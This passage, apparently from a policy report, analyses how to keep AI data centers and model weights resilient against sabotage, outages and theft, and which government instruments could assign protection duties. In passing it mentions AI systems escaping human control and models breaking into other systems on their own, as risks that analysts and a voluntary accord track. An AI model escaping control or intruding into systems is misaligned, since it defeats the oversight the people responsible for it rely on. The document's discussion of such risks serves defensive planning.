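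Protection deters less when an attack costs almost nothing to attempt. Suppose disabling a data center would be worth $1 billion to a rival, and better preparation cuts the chance of lasting disruption from 50% to 1%. The attack's expected value falls from $500 million to $10 million. This drop may deter a missile strike that risks a war, but a cyberattack that costs $1 million is still worth trying. Cheap attacks will therefore continue, and the defender has to be able to absorb them.

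Two other drawbacks, according to Mueller, are that defenders pay most of the cost up front and that an attacker can choose any weak point they have left open. Mueller assumes that armies and economies will need more than a few years to absorb AGI after it arrives. But the anonymous critic shares the fear behind MAIM that a self-improving system might widen a rival's lead too fast for anyone to adapt, so that riding out the transition would only postpone defeat. If that is right, spare data centers and new countermeasures would help much less.

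### Mutual restraint and the longer competition

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge more gradually and reach some fields much sooner than others, leaving no single moment when one country could dominate. He is more worried about a series of separate shocks, such as an engineered pathogen, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or a system that escapes human control.

His proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development. They would also work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence about foreign AI programs and keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind. The centerpiece is resilience across society as well as in the AI sector, including disaster recovery, public training and preparations to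 run essential systems in a reduced form.

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. In his view, peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, whereas MAIM would make striking first a standing policy. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. Promises may still have some value alongside Rideout, because China could mistake hardened and dispersed data centers for preparations to seize a decisive lead.

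Resilience could also affect who gains most from AI in peacetime. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) separates the sprint to develop advanced AI from the marathon of using it. The paper deals more with damage that AI itself causes, through accidents and misuse, than with attacks on data centers. Jackson expects frequent accidents, following Charles Perrow's argument that they are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Who gains most over time depends on how much benefit is left after subtracting the damage.

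For example, suppose one country gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents and disruption. A second country starts two years later and gains 90 a year but loses 15. The first keeps 60 a year and the second keeps 75, so the second catches up ten years after the first began. Jackson's scenarios, which are also hypothetical, support the claim that a slower but more resilient country could win, but they don't establish how likely that is.

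### Spare capacity in several places

The simplest way to survive the loss of machines is to have others ready. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the US think tank American Security Project, describes a fully fault-tolerant data center as one that duplicates its power, cooling and AI hardware. A duplicate of the Abilene site would cost about $31.2 billion more and need another 824 megawatts of power. A regional blackout could still stop both sites if they were next to each other. The think tank therefore recommends spreading important systems across several data centers in a region or, for the most extreme threats, across data centers hundreds of miles apart.

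Dispersal can also make spare capacity cheaper. With two sites, each must be able to carry the whole workload alone, so the owner buys twice the capacity it normally needs. With three sites, any two must be able to carry it, so the owner buys 50% extra. With five sites, the extra falls to 25%. These savings assume that the owner loses only one site at a time and can move the work to the others.

Cloud customers can already buy much of this redundancy. Providers divide each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centers with separate power and cooling. A customer can run copies of a service in several zones or pay more to run it in a second region.

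### Why shared suppliers matter more than the number of sites

The October 2025 outage in Amazon's Northern Virginia region exposed a weakness in this arrangement. It lasted about fourteen and a half hours, according to the *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A hidden defect in an automated system for managing network addresses left programs unable to find DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend (InfoQ, 2025). Customers then also had trouble starting new virtual machines.

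The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* notes that Amazon promises 99.99% uptime for DynamoDB when customers copy their data across zones. That allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, but the database had increased error rates for almost three hours during the outage. Keeping the zones in separate buildings didn't help because they all relied on the same address system.

Suppose a service runs at three sites and can keep running on any one of them. Each site has a 10% chance of failing in a crisis, independently of the others, so all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of crises. Now add a 2% chance that something they share, such as a power grid, stops all three at once. They can still fail separately in the other 98% of crises, so the total risk of a complete outage is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is about 21 times the risk without the shared dependency.

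| Number of sites | Nothing shared | 2% chance of a shared failure | 1% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% | 1.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 2.00% | 1.00% |

With a shared grid, adding a fourth site lowers the risk only from 2.10% to 2.01%, while halving the chance of a grid failure lowers it to 1.10%. Two sites with nothing in common are safer than ten on the same grid. Shared dependencies matter even more under attack, because an intelligent enemy will look for them and target them.

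Suppliers create similar links between sites that look independent. Three cloud companies in three countries may all use Nvidia chips made by TSMC, and one firmware flaw could affect all three. The American Security Project says that data centers also buy their cooling controllers, power distribution units and fire suppression controls from a small group of vendors. Sites can also fail together in a war. Iran's strikes in March 2026 hit Amazon facilities in both Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, so a customer with copies in the two countries could have lost them together.

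Shared suppliers also slow recovery. If attackers destroy large transformers at several sites, the owners all join the same queue for replacements. More factories would shorten the queue, but they would still need transformer steel, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute estimates that China produces over 70% of the world's supply. A company that wants to reduce its risk should therefore find out what its sites have in common before it pays for another.

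### Independent power and replacement parts

Most data centers have batteries and generators for short power cuts. Running a large AI site for weeks without the grid is much harder, and an on-site gas plant may only replace dependence on a shared grid with dependence on a shared gas supply. American Security Project reports that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, broke into about 200 US infrastructure organizations, including thirteen gas pipeline operators. A site with gas turbines needs a separate pipeline or fuel stored nearby to survive an attack on its usual supply.

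The Foreign Policy Research Institute suggests powering sites with small nuclear reactors, geothermal plants or renewables with large-scale storage. These would make a site less dependent on the grid and gas, but most would take years to build. Meanwhile, the American Security Project cites a Brookings estimate that seven of thirteen major US grid regions will fall below their critical safety margins by 2030.

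Data centers can also disrupt the grid. Some have unexpectedly disconnected from the eastern and Texas grids, and the American Security Project warns that a sudden change of more than 100 megawatts at one site could set off failures elsewhere. Owners therefore have to coordinate their switch to backup power with the grid operator. They also need a second source of cooling water. The largest sites use up to five million gallons a day, and many depend on small utilities with few technical staff.

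A reserve of spare parts would shorten repairs. The Foreign Policy Research Institute proposes a strategic stock of important grid components. Transformers suit this well because they remain useful for decades. Many large ones are built to order, however, so a reserve would work better if utilities agreed on common designs. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so it makes more sense to use spare chips for less urgent work than to store them.

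### Backups, rehearsals and fallback

Hardware is of little use without its software and data. A developer can copy terabytes of model weights to another region fairly easily, though each copy gives thieves another target. At least one backup should have no network connection, because an intruder who can delete the original may be able to delete connected copies too.

Staff also need to practice using their backups. During the October outage, according to Akamai, some written instructions for switching systems by hand required access to Amazon's control interfaces, which were unavailable. Akamai sells rival cloud services, so it gains from doubts about Amazon. Still, a rehearsal would expose this kind of mistake. In a useful exercise, staff work without the normal controls and measure how long recovery takes.

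The Foreign Policy Research Institute wants military commands to rehearse the loss of data centers and regional grids by testing backup computing, rerouting power and deciding which data to process first. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises about a fictional AI crisis. Participants prioritized more resilient infrastructure, rapid AI and cyber analysis, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. These are opinions from a game, but they agree with the experience of the Amazon outage.

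When recovery takes too long, users need another way to work. A company that depends on one developer's model can arrange access to another developer's, preferably on a different cloud. It has to test the replacement in advance, because two models may respond differently to the same instructions. A smaller model on the company's own machines could handle the most urgent tasks if the network failed.

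People can also take over the work of a system that has been attacked. In November 2023, Iranian hackers attacked the controllers of the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced the system into manual operation. This is only possible if people still know how to do the work. The American Security Project counts more than 440 federal uses of AI whose results are the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. Agencies that want a manual fallback will have to keep enough people trained to make those decisions without AI.

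### What large training clusters lack

Cloud customers have most of these tools, even if many don't use them. A bank can copy its records to another region and restart its software on ordinary machines. An AI developer can do much the same with a finished model if it can find enough suitable chips, but a frontier training run is much harder to move.

| Component | Ordinary cloud services | Large training clusters |
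|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Available for a fee, but limited if many customers need it at once | Seldom a second cluster of similar size |
| Dispersal | Common across zones and regions | Difficult, because the chips exchange so much data |
| Backups | Widely available | Developers save versions of the model, but need a cluster to continue training |
| Independent power | Generators for short outages | Few alternatives to the main supply for long outages |
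| Replacement parts | Providers stock ordinary parts | No large reserve of transformers or advanced chips |
| Rehearsed recovery | Tools exist, though customers may not practice with them | Restarts after small faults are routine, but moving to another site isn't |
| Fallback | Another provider, a smaller model or manual work | An older model can serve users, but nothing replaces the lost training time |

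Saved versions of a model limit the work lost in an attack, but losing the machines can cause a much longer delay. Suppose an attack destroys a cluster on day 60 of a 90-day training run, and the developer has a copy from the day before at another site. It loses one day of work and has 31 days of training left. If it can immediately get a cluster half the size, those 31 days become 62, and it finishes 32 days late. If it has to wait three months for that smaller cluster, it finishes about four months late.

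Finding those machines would be difficult. The American Security Project says 1% of data center capacity is available, apparently meaning that 1% of the space has no tenant. An attack on one large site could leave many customers competing for what remains. A developer could avoid this competition by reserving capacity in advance, or by agreeing with other customers on whose work would stop first in an emergency.

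### What continuity would cost

The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs at least $500 billion for computing and $2 billion for physical and cyber defenses by 2030, on top of current projections. The $500 billion would pay for about sixteen sites at Abilene's capital cost. The think tank doesn't publish a calculation for either number. It cites a Bain study on meeting computing demand for the first and a property broker's guide to data center costs for the second. The $500 billion therefore looks more like a general estimate for expanding capacity than the cost of keeping essential services running after an attack.

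Building more data centers also doesn't guarantee resilience, because if companies fill every new one with paying work, the country has no more computing in reserve. New sites on an overloaded grid could even make a shared failure more likely. A better estimate would start with the services that must continue, how long each can be interrupted, and how much computing they need in the meantime.

The anonymous critic says that Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout "relatively low-cost" and doubts the claim. The claim is reasonable for some parts of resilience. Offline backups, rehearsals and a list of shared suppliers cost little compared with a frontier training run. But duplicate clusters and independent power plants cost billions, and the engineers who build them can't spend that time on better models.

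Companies may underinvest in these expensive measures because they don't bear the whole cost of an outage. Suppose a spare cluster costs a developer $1 billion a year and prevents an outage that has a 2% chance of happening each year. If the outage would cost the developer $10 billion, the cluster saves it an average of only $200 million a year, so the developer won't buy it. If customers and the public would lose another $90 billion, the total saving averages $2 billion a year, twice the cluster's price. This gap between the developer's saving and the total saving is the main argument for subsidies or mandates.

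Some commercial incentives favor resilience. Jackson argues that companies that limit disruption can outperform competitors that adopted AI first, and cloud providers already charge customers extra for redundancy. Companies can also earn money from spare machines by running work that can stop at short notice. But buyers find it hard to judge how well a provider would survive a rare attack, and a developer in a close race may regard all its research as urgent. FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, requires redundancy for high-impact federal systems. The American Security Project notes that these rules don't cover commercial AI data centers, including those that serve privately owned infrastructure.

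### Resilience after a theft

Resilience doesn't help recover stolen weights. This is a serious objection to Rideout because theft may be what a rival wants most. Mueller himself suggests that China might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. Destroying the data centers would undermine that plan, so making them harder to destroy would deter an attack China had little wish to carry out.

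The wider preparations that Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr recommend can still limit the harm a thief does with the model. If a hostile state uses stolen AI to search for flaws in a power company's software, it will find fewer if the company has already fixed them. If it uses the model to design a pathogen, better disease detection and vaccine production will save lives. Both measures work no matter where the attacker got the model. But they can't restore the developer's commercial lead, and they take much longer to put in place than the weights take to copy.

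## Who should provide protection and with which policy instruments

Companies own most AI infrastructure, but the harm from losing it reaches people who have never dealt with those companies. Governments and analysts consider three ways to divide the duty to protect it. Companies could protect themselves under pressure from contracts and competition. Governments could regulate and help them, as they already do with power companies and banks. Or a government could run the most sensitive AI work itself, or at least guard it.

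### Companies under contract and market pressure

The case for leaving protection to companies is that they know their own systems and can act quickly. OpenAI's engineers know where the copies of its weights are and can change access rights in an afternoon, while a regulator might need a year to write a rule about them. A developer also stands to lose billions of dollars if someone steals its model. Large customers can demand better security without waiting for a new law, and move their business if they don't get it.

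The US government currently relies mainly on voluntary agreements. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the companies promised to put controls on their models, set up an internal team to check those controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee oversee both. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), though President Trump called it "morally binding".

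The White House announced target dates after a meeting on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same January date.

Even if the companies meet every deadline, the accord will do little to stop a foreign spy. Its controls mainly monitor what models do, such as whether they help with a chemical attack or break into other systems on their own. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed it, but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which host much of the industry's computing, have not. At Abilene, for example, the accord covers the tenant but not the landlord.

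### Why a company's losses understate the public's

Developers spend too little on preventing theft and buy too few spare clusters because other people would bear much of the harm. Gekker and colleagues add that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last.

Suppose a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion, and the chance of a theft is 20% a year without extra protection. Each layer halves that chance. The figures are invented, but they show where the two calculations part:

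| Layer | Yearly cost | Chance of theft afterwards | Average yearly saving for the developer | Average yearly saving for everyone, developer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 10% | $500 million | $5 billion |
| 2 | $400 million | 5% | $250 million | $2.5 billion |
| 3 | $1 billion | 2.5% | $125 million | $1.25 billion |
| 4 | $2 billion | 1.25% | $63 million | $625 million |

The developer buys only one layer of protection, because a second would cost it more than it saves. The country as a whole would gain from having three layers, but not from adding a fourth. This is a reason for more protection than companies choose, but not for unlimited protection.

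Competition widens the gap. A developer that holds back a model for three months to secure it bears the whole cost of the delay, and its rivals may take its customers in the meantime. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs its shareholders nothing extra. In *The Algorithm and the Alliance*, Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, accepts that companies should seek returns for their shareholders and concludes that governments therefore can't outsource their responsibility for public safety.

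### Why a service contract is not a defense plan

Customers may not be able to close the gap through their contracts with cloud providers, because service-level agreements usually offer only a refund when a service fails. Suppose a provider refunds the whole monthly bill when availability falls below 95%. A hospital group that pays $1 million a month would get $1 million back after a two-day outage, even if the outage cost it $30 million.

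Cloud contracts also commonly excuse the provider for events beyond its control, including war, when an army would need the service most. An availability promise doesn't cover theft, so the provider wouldn't break it if someone copied a model's weights without interrupting the service.

A defense plan has to settle matters that such contracts usually leave open, including which users come first when computing capacity runs short, who may order a site to disconnect from the network, and who guards the transformers. Rough warns that national interests may come second to commercial uptime targets and the compliance rules of several countries. A government with enough buying power could negotiate better terms, but the patients of a hospital that uses the same data center cannot, because they have no contract with the provider.

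### Companies regulated and supported as critical infrastructure

Governments regulate privately owned power companies and banks partly because their failure would hurt people who have no contract with them. Common rules for AI would make every competitor pay for the same minimum protection, so developers would not fall behind by being careful. In return, companies would get help that they cannot buy. In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, the US think tank CSIS calls for the government to classify frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them threat intelligence and rapid help after an attack.

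The main weakness of this approach is that a regulator has to know what to require. RAND's experts could not agree on what would stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. A regulator could set a minimum that stops criminals but not such a state, or impose costly measures that no one has shown to be sufficient. A company might also take only the security measures that an inspector can check.

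Regulators need staff as well. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer urged Congress in November 2026 to ensure that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has enough people, technology and money. Senate appropriators have proposed increasing the agency's funding and protecting its staffing levels. An agency that struggles to help water utilities would find it hard to supervise the world's most advanced computing sites.

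### A state-run or state-secured project

A government could instead bring frontier development under its own control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how a US project of this kind could reduce its risks, without taking a position on whether the country should have one. The best argument for centralization is that companies may be unable to stop a determined state by themselves. Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 on RAND's scale in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They think SL5 would take at least five years and the active support of national security agencies. Governments, unlike companies, can run counterintelligence operations and guard secret sites.

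In a milder, state-secured version, the company would keep its staff and its model but work in a government facility under government protection. Gekker and colleagues suggest starting with the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already guard nuclear material and secrets.

The main weakness of both versions is concentration, because a single national project gives attackers one obviously important target. Public ownership doesn't guarantee good security either, as the 2016 theft from South Korea's military data center showed. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a project without enough caution and security could harm national security more than leaving development in private hands. She proposes safeguards that include a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of a new model. A rival could also see a takeover as a bid for dominance, which under MAIM is a reason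 for sabotage.

The three approaches suit different assets. Market pressure works reasonably well against ordinary outages, because customers notice them and can leave. Regulation fits sites whose failure would spread to the public. State protection is easiest to justify for the few models whose theft would be dangerous and irreversible. But such a model can move to an ordinary commercial data center on the day it goes on sale.

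### Critical infrastructure status

In the United States, the president can make data centers a critical infrastructure sector without a new law. A presidential memorandum of April 2024, NSM-22, lists 16 such sectors and gives each a lead federal agency. The American Security Project found in June 2026 that data centers had no sector of their own. Several agencies each cover part of the industry, but none is responsible for leading the national response to an attack on it. The White House named data centers as critical infrastructure in its March cyber strategy but left them without their own sector or a lead agency.

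The think tank wants the president to add AI data centers as a 17th sector under CISA, with a permanent body to coordinate the agencies for water, energy and communications. This would give one agency the job of studying risks and organizing a response. It would create few enforceable duties by itself, because a presidential memorandum directs agencies, not private companies.

American Security Project would designate data centers, while CSIS would designate frontier AI companies. At Abilene, American Security Project's proposal would cover the buildings and power equipment, and CSIS's would cover OpenAI and its model weights. A government that adopted only one would leave out either OpenAI or the data center's landlord.

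Neither proposal would settle who defends US-linked data centers abroad. The American Security Project finds no legal framework that defines the US government's security obligations toward them or establishes who is liable if a war puts them out of service.

### Minimum standards

Agencies such as NIST write security standards, but these bind a company only if a law, regulator or contract adopts them. The United States has no general federal security baseline for commercial AI data centers. Between 70% and 77% of critical infrastructure operators are privately owned, so they fall outside FedRAMP, the program for federal cloud services.

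The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centers for military and intelligence work. Almost a year later, the government had not produced the standards for them, according to the American Security Project. The think tank also wants minimum cybersecurity standards for commercial sites, with stricter requirements for sites that are larger, handle more sensitive work or depend on shared local power and water.

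Gekker and colleagues argue that standards should set requirements that an inspector can measure. An order to "adequately protect" model weights leaves each company to decide what that means, whereas an inspector can test compliance with a rule that sets how soon monitoring must detect an intruder and how many false alarms are acceptable. Gekker and colleagues also want standards to specify who in a company is responsible for responding to an incident.

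### Independent audits

State governments have acted first on audits. Illinois has legislated for safety audits of AI developers, and California has passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. At the federal level, the audits in the White House accord are voluntary.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would go further. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and deals with third-party audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the version introduced in July would have barred states from adding their own duties in these areas. In November, one of the bill's sponsors released an outline that would let more protective state laws stand.

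As of December 2, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Democrats won both houses in the November elections, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds that the direction of the party's AI policy is unclear. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects pressure for frontier safety rules but notes that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

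A safety audit can confirm that a model refuses to help build a weapon without testing whether an intruder could copy the model. To test security, auditors need to see the access records, the building and the contracts between tenant and landlord. They also need hackers as skilled as the expected attacker. Gekker and colleagues propose using government hackers, who have tools and intelligence that private testers lack. Their broader call for more auditing deserves some caution because Irregular has a commercial interest in it.

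Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, has a similar limit. It would require developers to let the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. Government access is currently voluntary under an executive order of June 2, which lets developers grant it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. The mandatory reviews would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so a developer could pass one and still guard its weights poorly.

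### Incident reporting

Under CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, CISA must write rules requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. In June 2026, the American Security Project wrote that the reporting requirements for individual facilities were still to come, and that the government could not tailor them to data centers until data centers had their own sector. No general rule requires owners to report physical intrusions, so they rarely do, and no one knows how common these intrusions are.

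A report is useful mainly if others can act on it quickly. Gekker and colleagues want developers to share near misses too, and to write plans that specify who may cut off a customer's access, pause training or return to an earlier version of a model. At a shared site, such a plan has to cover more than one company, because the landlord may be the first to see strange traffic but only the developer can tell whether its model was involved.

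Reporting also carries risks for the company. A report can prompt lawsuits and alarm customers, and an attacker who obtained the collected reports would have a list of weaknesses. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and strong security for the reporting system.

### Sharing classified threat intelligence

If an intelligence agency learns that foreign hackers are preparing to attack a developer, it can share the details only with people who have security clearances, or it can remove whatever would reveal its source and share the rest. Companies also need legal protection to share information with the government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected them from liability for sharing signs of an attack, but it lapsed in September 2025. Congress then extended it temporarily, most recently to September 30, 2026,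 according to the American Security Project, which wants a permanent replacement.

Banks, hospitals and energy companies already have their own centers for exchanging warnings. The AI Action Plan proposed one for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues still treated such a center as something to be created. They credited the Frontier Model Forum with coordinating some leading developers, but found gaps in its membership and in its operational work on security.

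Exchanging information with competitors can also raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development, and Crowell & Moring thinks the regular meetings under the White House accord could raise similar concerns. A government could reduce the risk by defining which security information companies may share. IFP proposes that intelligence agencies not only warn of threats to US AI companies but also act against them.

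### Government vetting of staff

Employers' usual checks cover criminal records and previous jobs. A government investigation can also examine debts, foreign contacts and travel, and giving a false answer can be a crime. Gekker and colleagues give two examples of what employers' checks may miss. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs at US companies, and a court convicted an engineer who had taken confidential AI hardware designs and software from Google to help China.

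The government grants formal clearances only for work that involves classified information, and no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centers. Gekker and colleagues suggest a lighter check that borrows parts of the clearance process, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. Such checks would need clearer legal authority, because the government would be investigating people in private jobs that involve no state secrets.

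Even a good check produces many false alarms when spies are rare. Suppose two of 2,000 employees work for a foreign intelligence service. If a check flags 80% of spies and 2% of everyone else, it will flag one or two spies and about 40 innocent people. The employer then has to investigate them all or take them off sensitive work. Gekker and colleagues warn that excessive restrictions can slow research and drive away talented staff.

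Vetting also has to depend on a person's access to the systems rather than on their employer. Checking only OpenAI's researchers would leave out the technicians who replace chips in Oracle's machines and the contractors who maintain the cooling.

### Joint investment

Governments can pay for protection that companies would not buy on their own. In the example above, the second layer of security costs $400 million a year and saves the developer $250 million, so a subsidy of slightly more than $150 million would persuade the developer to buy it. The third layer would need a subsidy of about $875 million, which is less than the $1.125 billion that layer saves everyone else.

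In the United States, public money has so far gone mainly to joint research and less to joint security. The budget law of 2025 gave the Department of Energy $150 million through 2026 for its national laboratories to build AI models with industry. The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer. CSIS warns that someone hacking a shared research network for commercial secrets might seem to be spying on nuclear work, and that the United States might respond far more harshly than it would to ordinary theft.

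Funding is also easier to promise than to sustain. According to Gekker and colleagues, successful US partnerships between government and industry often have contracts of more than twenty years. Building up to SL5 would outlast at least one presidential term and several generations of chips.

### Procurement terms

A government can demand better security in its own contracts without regulating anyone else. FedRAMP already works this way. Rough would extend the approach by requiring critical government work to stay in hardened facilities on US soil, with computing spread over several sites. Gekker and colleagues point to a proposed section of the 2026 defense authorization act that would set physical and cybersecurity requirements for AI bought by the Pentagon.

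How much security a government can obtain through procurement depends on how much the company wants the contract. A cloud provider that earns billions from the government may secure an entire cloud region to keep that business. A developer that earns most of its money from consumers could build one secure site for the government and leave its other copies of the model without added protection.

### Emergency production powers

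The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president support or direct industries that the country needs for its defense. President Trump used it for the power supply in April 2026. According to *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026), he formally determined that the limits of the electric grid posed a growing threat to national defense. In a second formal determination, he found that financial risks, slow regulation and market barriers were holding up large energy projects.

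The determinations rely on a section of the act that allows purchases and other financial support to expand domestic production. They could help factories make more transformers, which would shorten repairs after an attack. They don't require anyone to guard transformers or give the federal government control over the states. Less than three months after the determinations appeared, New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind. She wanted to keep residents from paying for power lines to data centers that might never be built.

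That concern has some basis. PJM, the grid operator for a region of more than 67 million people, pays power suppliers years in advance to be available. Its independent market monitor estimated that data centers accounted for about $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion total in one auction. About $6.2 billion of that came from forecasts of new demand rather than data centers already running. The estimate largely holds the supply of power fixed, so it doesn't show that data centers alone caused the high price. In March, large technology companies pledged to pay the full cost of the infrastructure they need, but Sofi notes that no single institution controls both the wholesale forecasts and the retail bills.

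The same act also gives the president more forceful powers to require companies to accept defense contracts and to control the distribution of essential supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a government could use these powers to direct scarce chips to its own project and leave private developers unable to train frontier models. She adds that people disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Rough wants procedures for emergency nationalization written in advance. Owners would then at least know what to expect, though advance notice might also make investors more reluctant to build.

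### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes to others. If the developer in the example had to cover the other $45 billion, it would buy all three worthwhile layers of security without a subsidy. In practice, the victims of a cyberattack would have to prove that the attacker used a stolen model and that the developer had been careless with it. Even if they succeeded, few companies could pay damages on that scale.

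General liability law already applies to AI companies, but how far it extends is uncertain. According to Baker Botts, a federal task force created in October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering whether and how existing liability laws can hold these companies accountable. The task force's report is due around the beginning of February 2027. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, but this consumer protection work relates only indirectly to security.

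Insurance could encourage better protection if insurers charged less for well-defended sites, but it works poorly for the attacks that matter most here. Property insurance usually excludes war, and since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from the most serious state-backed attacks. Such exclusions can also lead to years of argument over who was responsible. The drug company Merck suffered heavy losses from the NotPetya malware in 2017, and it took until 2023 for a New Jersey appeals court to rule that a war exclusion did not defeat its claim.

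Nuclear insurance is a possible model. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, they all contribute to the remainder, up to a limit. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care about the safety of the others' reactors. A similar pool for AI would give developers a stake in the security of their least secure competitor, though only a few large companies would be sharing a very large loss.

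### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The European Union has gone further than the United States in making security a legal duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026 and made requests about security practices that month.

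The AI Act requires an "adequate" level of protection, the kind of wording Gekker and colleagues criticize, so much depends on what the Commission accepts as adequate. A separate EU directive, NIS2, covers cloud providers and data center operators and requires them to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. If Abilene were in Europe, the landlord and the developer would both have legal duties.

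The United Kingdom designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This brought closer government support in an emergency but no new legal duties for owners. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced by the government in November 2025, would require larger data centers to manage their security risks and report serious incidents. It leaves many details to later regulations, so not all of these duties would take effect when the bill passes. The bill covers operators of data centers and other essential services, but does not require developers to protect model weights.

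China is closest to a state-secured system, although private companies build many of its leading models. Its regulations on critical information infrastructure, in force since September 2021, require designated operators to assess their security every year and to vet the people in key positions. The police and state security services must help with the vetting. US developers lack this kind of government support. However, the Chinese authorities do not publish a full list of designated operators, so outsiders cannot tell which AI data centers the rules cover. A Chinese provider's close relationship with the state would also make its assurances less convincing to a foreign government that feared espionage.

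### Which instruments the doctrines need

The table gives the position in early December 2026. "None known" marks an instrument that no government appears to have.

| Instrument | Doctrine it helps most | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure status for data centers | Resilience | In force in the UK; no separate sector in the US |
| Binding security duties for developers | Hardening | In force in the EU |
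| Binding standard designed to stop top-priority state operations | Hardening | **None known** |
| Independent audits | Hardening | Illinois has legislated for safety audits; the White House accord is voluntary |
| Incident reporting | Persistent engagement and punishment | In force in the EU; US rules for facilities still pending in June 2026 |
| Center for sharing classified intelligence with AI developers | Persistent engagement | **None known**; the US has proposed an AI information-sharing center |
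| Government vetting of private staff | Hardening | In force in China for designated infrastructure; in the US only for classified work |
| Joint investment in commercial sites at SL5 | Hardening | **None known**; the US funds joint AI research |
| Security terms in government contracts | Hardening and resilience | FedRAMP is in force in the US |
| Emergency production powers | Resilience | In use in the US for power supply |
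| Specific liability for harm done with stolen weights | Hardening | **None known**; general liability law may apply |
| Public insurance for state attacks on AI data centers | Resilience | **None known** |
| Legal commitment to defend privately owned data centers abroad | Punishment | **None known** |
| Access for a rival state's inspectors to private data centers | MAIM | **None known** |

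## Whether data centers can be defended against physical attack

Hardening, resilience and MAIM rest on different assumptions about whether owners can affordably protect a large, fixed commercial site from drones and missiles. If they can, hardening could protect against destruction as well as theft, and the last steps on MAIM's ladder of escalation would be much less threatening. If they can't, owners have to plan on losing sites, and a rival willing to use force can always set an AI project back.

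Before 2026, there was almost no experience to show whether data centers could be defended against physical attack. Since March, Iran, Russia and Ukraine have all hit commercial data centers. SMEX, a digital rights organization in Beirut, cites civil society reports that US and Israeli forces also struck at least two in Tehran.

### The strikes in the Gulf

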